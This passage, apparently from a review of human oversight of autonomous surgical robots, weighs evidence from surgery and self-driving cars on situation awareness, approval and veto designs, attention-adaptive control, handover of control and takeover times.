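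The researchers first interviewed six perfusionists, who saw fatigue as the main cause of errors and attributed it to long hours of scanning monitors and answering alarms. Crowding, alarms and competing conversations also made it hard to hear colleagues. The perfusionists needed to know blood test results, pump pressure, the timing of medication and the stage of the operation, but this information was scattered across screens, records and people.

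The first sketch of the display therefore included a live feed of events in the operation. Four perfusionists commented on it, and the researchers changed the design to suit what they needed:

- The feed covered surgery, anaesthesia, nursing and perfusion, so that a perfusionist could prepare for the next stage without having to ask.
- Each team had its own colour, and users could filter events by team and type.
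- The feed sat next to the monitor of the patient's vital signs, where perfusionists already look.
- They could also review it after the operation.

The perfusionists wanted recommendations to be optional, since they might have no time to answer them. One said that a compulsory response would meet "a lot of resistance" and preferred suggestions that time out. They liked explanations in the form of a decision tree better than a table of probabilities or a description of what would have to change for another action to be right. One perfusionist said the tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well". That is a good reason to test decision trees, but the explanation people prefer may not help them catch errors.

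Five perfusionists then tried an interactive version on a tablet and completed 84 per cent of their tasks without help. They had most trouble filtering the feed and switching between the mode for surgery and the mode for later review. In a real operation, a perfusionist who forgot that a filter was on would miss the events it hid, and one in the wrong mode might mistake an old event for a current one.

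Seelam and colleagues reported design needs but did not measure situation awareness, reliance on the recommendations or effects on patients. Experts had written the recommendations by hand. The researchers also point out that an event feed and reminders don't need AI.

In a robotic operating room, a similar feed could show the anaesthetist that the surgeon has paused the robot, or how many stitches remain. It would have to record events accurately, which one perfusionist saw as the hard part. The assistant would still have to call out the most urgent news, such as losing his grip on the bowel, because the feed would be too slow.

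## Keeping the supervisor involved and handing back control

Displays, sounds and recommendations change what the surgeon knows, but her job is still to watch and step in if necessary. A manufacturer can also change the job so that she has to keep thinking about the tissue. For example, the robot could wait for her approval before each stitch, or move the needle only while she guides it. The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris gives this idea some support, because people who kept more control lost less awareness.

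The table compares four such designs for a join of 20 stitches. The times are invented. The effects on awareness are predictions because researchers have rarely measured them.

| Design | What the surgeon does | Cost in time and interruptions | Likely effect on awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Presses a pedal before each stitch | 20 interruptions; 80 seconds, at 4 seconds each | She has to attend to every stitch, but may start pressing out of habit |
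| Veto | Stops any stitch she doesn't want | No interruptions, but the robot has to give her time to object | It helps her if she is watching and does nothing if she isn't |
| Shared control | Guides the instrument together with the robot | Her hands are busy for the whole join | She feels each movement, so she should know where the needle is |
| Adaptive control | Does more or less of the work as her workload or attention changes | Few interruptions, but at moments she doesn't choose | Her workload may stay manageable, but she has to keep track of who is doing what |

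### Approving or vetoing each step

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes an industrial robot that starts each step only after its operator has validated the last one. The system gives feedback at the end of each step, and the operator can then have the robot repeat it or can take over by hand. The robot can also return to its last known safe state. The arrangement is evidently practical, but it appears that no one has tested whether it improves operators' situation awareness.

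The main risk is that approving stitches becomes a habit. With the earlier figures, a surgeon who did 200 joins a year would approve 4,000 stitches, of which only about 20 would be badly aimed, so she might well start pressing the pedal without looking. She can also judge only what she sees before the needle moves, so her approval can't prevent an error if the needle starts to drift a second later.

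With a veto, the robot shows the next stitch and goes ahead unless the surgeon objects. If she has turned to talk to the anaesthetist, it starts sewing anyway, whereas a robot that needs approval would wait for her. The robot also has to give her enough time to object. The surgeon who had lost track in the earlier example needed 6.5 seconds, and waiting that long before every stitch would add 130 seconds to the join, more than the approvals would take. A veto therefore saves time only if the robot can use the wait for something else, such as pulling the previous stitch tight.

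The robot could instead ask for help only when its uncertainty is high. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts this with leaving the person to decide when to intervene, which requires continuously monitoring the robot and predicting what it will do next. The researchers tried the approach on soft tissue using a research version of the da Vinci, with real people available to step in. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* includes a similar arrangement in its definition of high-level autonomy: the robot may temporarily hand over control if its uncertainty exceeds a safe limit.

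If the robot requested approval only when its confidence was low, the surgeon would be spared most of her 4,000 approvals. But the robot would not request approval for a stitch if its confidence was high and it was wrong, and she would have less reason to be watching when that happened.

### A drill that slows when the surgeon looks away

*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses shared control, in which the person and the robot move the same instrument, to keep the surgeon's attention on the task. Pedicle screws hold the spine steady during a spinal fusion, and the surgeon drills a pilot hole in the vertebra for each one. She wears an augmented-reality headset that shows an enlarged model of the vertebra, the planned path and the drill. She holds a handle that moves with the drill and lets her feel the force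 on it.

The headset also tracks her eyes. The software calculates what share of the last 2 seconds she spent looking steadily at the vertebra, the drill or the path, smooths the result, and uses it to set how much of the drilling the robot does:

*robot's share = (attention − 0.1) ÷ 0.8*

If the supervisor's attention is above 0.9, the robot takes the lead and drills at 1 mm per second. If it is below 0.1, the robot stops pushing and the drill advances only if she pushes it. Between those levels, the two share the work. At 0.5, for example, the robot contributes half its usual push. The robot keeps the drill on the planned line throughout.

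If the supervisor has been watching closely and then looks away completely, the robot would take 1.8 seconds to give up the lead even without the smoothing, and the drill would advance about 1 mm in that time. The smoothing would add some delay.

Three people tested the system by drilling holes 30 mm deep in artificial bone. Each drilled once with the robot in full control, once by hand and once with shared control. Partway through, they had to do mental arithmetic on a separate screen for 20 seconds. Chen and colleagues reported that shared control was the safest and required the least physical effort, but gave the results only as a chart.

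They measured safety by how far the drill moved during the arithmetic. A robot in full control keeps drilling at 1 mm per second whether or not anyone is watching, so it could cover 20 mm in that time. A system designed to stop when people look away was bound to do better on this measure. The experiment shows that the mechanism worked for three people, but it did not measure their awareness.

#### When the estimate of attention is wrong

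The more dangerous error is to treat a distracted surgeon as attentive, because the system would then provide no protection. She can stare at the drill while thinking about something else, and the robot will keep the lead because the software only tracks where she is looking.

The opposite error is to treat an attentive surgeon as distracted. If she checks the patient's blood pressure on another screen, the software counts this as looking away and the drill slows down. Eye trackers also occasionally lose track of people's eyes, as happened in *Adaptive automation*, a driving experiment. These errors mostly cause delays, but she could also learn from them to keep staring at the drill and neglect the rest of the patient.

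That driving experiment used the opposite rule, with the automation taking over when the driver looked away. Each rule suits its machine, because a drill stays where it is when nobody pushes it, whereas a moving car needs somebody or something to steer it. A suturing robot could use the drill's rule between stitches, but letting go with the needle halfway through the bowel wall might tear the tissue.

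### A suction tool that responds to workload

*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that does more when the surgeon seems overloaded. Surgeons can clear blood with a suction tool controlled from the console, but they have to stop using one of their main instruments to do it. In this system, a third robotic arm clears the blood by itself. It finds the largest pool in the camera image, marks it on the surgeon's screen so that she can keep her instruments out of the way, and moves there in a straight line.

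The arm starts only when sensors indicate a high workload. The user wears a cap with 32 electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity, and glasses that track the eyes and pupils. Software classifies the workload as high or low. It was right 80 per cent of the time with 125 seconds of data, and nearly as often with 25 seconds.

That figure probably overstates how well the system works. Barragan and colleagues trained and tested the software on different parts of the same people's sessions, so it may do worse with someone new. They also labelled every exercise with bleeding as high workload and every exercise without it as low. The software may therefore have learned to recognise when people were dealing with blood, which is not quite the same as recognising when they were overloaded.

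Students then did a suturing exercise on a bleeding simulator, with and without the robot's help. (The paper gives the number of participants as ten in one place and eight in another.)

| Measure | Student controls suction | Robot controls suction |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 486 s | 334 s |
| Times the student switched to or from the suction tool | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Time the two main instruments were idle | 48% and 55% | 21% and 37% |
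| Workload, as students rated it, out of 60 | 35 | 23 |
| Workload, as the sensors estimated it, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.53 (no significant difference) |

The robot clearly helped, but perhaps because of the extra arm rather than the sensors. Barragan and colleagues did not compare the system with one that cleared blood whenever it saw any, which would need neither electrodes nor 25 seconds of data. The workload estimated from the sensors barely fell, and the researchers suggested that the suction tool had added a new difficulty by blocking the view.

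#### When the estimate of workload is wrong

Suppose the surgeon's workload is high a quarter of the time, and the software correctly classifies 80 per cent of both high and low periods. In 100 estimates, it detects 20 of the 25 high periods and raises 15 false alarms in the 75 low periods. The arm therefore starts 35 times, and 15 of those starts (43 per cent) come when she doesn't need help.

The suction tool may start when it isn't needed and move into the surgeon's view without warning. It may also fail to start when it is needed, leaving blood to collect when she is busiest. She can take over the tool herself, but this adds to the workload the system was supposed to reduce.

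Even when the system correctly estimates that the surgeon's workload is high, it cannot distinguish bleeding from any other cause, as Barragan and colleagues acknowledged. If the surgeon were struggling with a difficult stitch, the arm might start clearing a harmless pool of blood nearby.

The same approach would be riskier for the suturing robot. If the robot took over more of the sewing whenever the surgeon was overloaded, it would do the most on its own when she was least able to check it. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, warned that if a system changes its share of the work without the operator's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of the automation. They proposed an interface for military robots in which the operator chooses what to delegate and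 when. They reported no experiment, but the warning seems sound, because a surgeon who doesn't know that the robot has taken over a task has a new kind of mode confusion.

### From the request to the first action

The surgeon may eventually have to take the needle back, however involved she is. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgeons' work with robots, recommends that every automated function come with a declared handover plan, failure modes and override rights. A handover plan for the suturing robot might look like this.

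| Stage | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Signals that it needs her and gives the reason, such as "edge hidden" | Turns her attention back to the needle |
| Safe state | Stops sewing; holds the needle still outside the tissue, or lets it follow the tissue if it is inside | Nothing yet |
| Rebuilding awareness | Shows where the needle is, how tight the thread is and which stitch is unfinished | Works out what went wrong and what will happen if she moves |
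| First action | Releases the instrument once she confirms that she is ready | Moves the needle, or withdraws it |
| Return | Measures the tissue again and shows which stitches it counts as done | Checks the new plan and approves it |

The safe state matters most because it gives the supervisor time for the steps that follow. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a robot for assisting surgeons that has a separate program to monitor for faults. When the program detects one, it stops the robot's current action and blocks further movement until someone explicitly restarts the robot. This prevents the robot from starting again while a person's hand is in the way.

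Remote control adds the problem of delay. In *HELP* (2026), people correct robots through a virtual-reality link. When a robot receives a takeover signal, it immediately deletes its planned movements, since it might otherwise carry out an old command after the operator thought she was in charge. It then stands by until the operator's view is synchronised, since she might otherwise steer by a picture of where the robot used to be.

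The return of control to the robot is easy to overlook. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts mapped out the work of remote drivers. In their account, the driver assesses the situation before doing anything, guides the vehicle back to a safe state afterwards, and keeps monitoring it once it is driving itself again. One expert stressed that the vehicle must signal to the driver when self-driving is available. Similarly, a surgeon who has placed two stitches by hand needs to know whether the robot has registered them.

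Surgical researchers have paid little attention to any of this. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that they rarely assess how well a robot hands over control, although time is crucial. No surgical study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how long surgeons take to resume control of an autonomous robot. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon finished one appendix removal by hand after a safety stop, but a single case is not enough to draw general conclusions about takeover.

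*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) shows how awkward the first action can be. A robot held the thread while a surgeon sewed artificial tissue in rounds of five stitches. The surgeon could easily correct small errors by nudging the thread a few millimetres, but in two rounds the robot missed by so much that the surgeon had to put down the needle holder or forceps to correct it. Even an alert surgeon cannot respond in half a second when her hands are full.

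### How long takeover takes

The best measurements of takeover time come from driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. They measured takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A few drivers in any group tend to take much longer than the rest, so a car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time to respond.

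A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that quick responses can come with abrupt braking, large sideways movements and smaller safety margins. The effect of warning time also shows this. The table combines results from Liang and colleagues, from *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, and from road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*. The results come from different experiments, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

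| Warning before the hazard | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| About 0.5 s | Two real cars gave this much warning before leaving their lane, which is too little for a safe takeover |
| 3 s | Drivers reacted fastest |
| 7 s | Drivers reacted more safely and with less strain than at 3 s, but another study found that their awareness was still low |
| 16 to 30 s | Awareness was best |

Drivers can evidently act well before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues calculated that the warning times researchers recommended were on average 6 seconds longer than the takeover itself. They also cautioned that drivers may mistake very long warnings for false alarms.

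If the surgeon took the average of 2.65 seconds from those studies plus the 6 extra seconds, the takeover would last nearly 9 seconds, but the drifting needle reaches the vessel in 5. Surgery differs so much from driving that this sum is only a rough guide, but it suggests that in an urgent fault the robot should stop the needle before handing over control. Cars can do something similar. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the car gave the driver increasingly insistent warnings for 30 seconds and then stopped.

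#### A driving test on a surgical console

In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) turned a da Vinci surgical console into a driving simulator by fitting a steering wheel to its handles. Fifteen drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a message on a phone while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded and they had to take over. In half of the scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped in front of the car and was 3 seconds away. In the others, the alarm was false.

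Drivers who crashed had taken over in 2.82 seconds on average, and those who didn't had taken 2.70, so takeover time made no detectable difference to whether they crashed. Awareness seemed to matter more. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers who answered more questions correctly about what had happened were less likely to crash (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55). Across all four scenarios, the link was weak and could have been due to chance.

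Levendovics and colleagues concluded that comprehension, level 2 of awareness, was decisive, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Many of the questions tested perception at most, such as one about the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. The drivers also answered after the scenario had ended, so a crash may have affected what they remembered.

### Why a hand on the controls is not awareness

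Experiments with cars suggest that requiring the surgeon to keep her foot on the pause pedal and her eyes on the screen would not be enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation could not detect. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the object while looking at it.

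Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the same 76 drivers in more detail. The object came fully into view about 3 seconds before the car reached it. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner than the others, and some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to deal with the object, although the researchers had told them about the car's limits beforehand.

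These drivers perceived the object but wrongly predicted what the car would do, a failure at level 3. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, and people who have just let a car hit something may be more inclined to say they trusted it.

Liang and colleagues give another reason not to rely on hand readiness. Drivers take nearly the same time to get their hands ready in different situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. Similarly, a surgeon could grasp the handles within a second and still not know which way the needle is pointing.

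Checking whether supervisors have their hands on the controls can also backfire. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described accidentally switching the automation off while trying to show the car that they were holding the wheel. Others missed an attention check, and the car told them to take over even though they had just shown signs of not paying attention. A better check would test the surgeon's understanding, for example by occasionally asking her to point to where the next stitch will land.

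### Practice and loss of skill

Telling supervisors about a machine's limits is evidently not enough, since the drivers on the test track already knew them. Experiencing failures may help more. Levendovics and colleagues found that drivers' awareness scores rose slightly with each scenario, while their takeover times stayed the same. However, the questions changed between scenarios, so the later ones may have been easier. In an experiment with 75 drivers, Louw (2016) also found that people adjusted where they looked when similar events recurred. On this evidence, it is reasonable to rehearse failures with surgeons, but not to assume they will respond faster afterwards.

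Rehearsal should cover both when to take over and what to do next. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared people with different levels of experience as they supervised a robot that drove itself around obstacles. Novices intervened early, while experts waited until the robot had difficulty and then steered it away from where it had failed. Novices and people with moderate experience often steered it in an unhelpful direction, causing detours. Early intervention can therefore be a sign of uncertainty. In surgery, however, waiting can also be dangerous, because the first sign of difficulty may be a torn bowel.

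Surgeons who stop sewing by hand may lose the skill they need to take over from a robot. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of human factors, argues that clinicians must keep enough manual ability to intervene when a robot fails. The advice is sensible, but no study appears to have measured whether lost skill makes takeover from a surgical robot slower or worse. Among the 15 drivers at the da Vinci console, driving experience was unrelated to awareness, takeover time or crashes. However, they were mostly young adults and had practised in the simulator for only a minute, so the result is weak evidence about surgeons who have not sewn by hand for two years. Hospitals have no good basis yet for deciding how many joins a surgeon should sew by hand to stay in practice.
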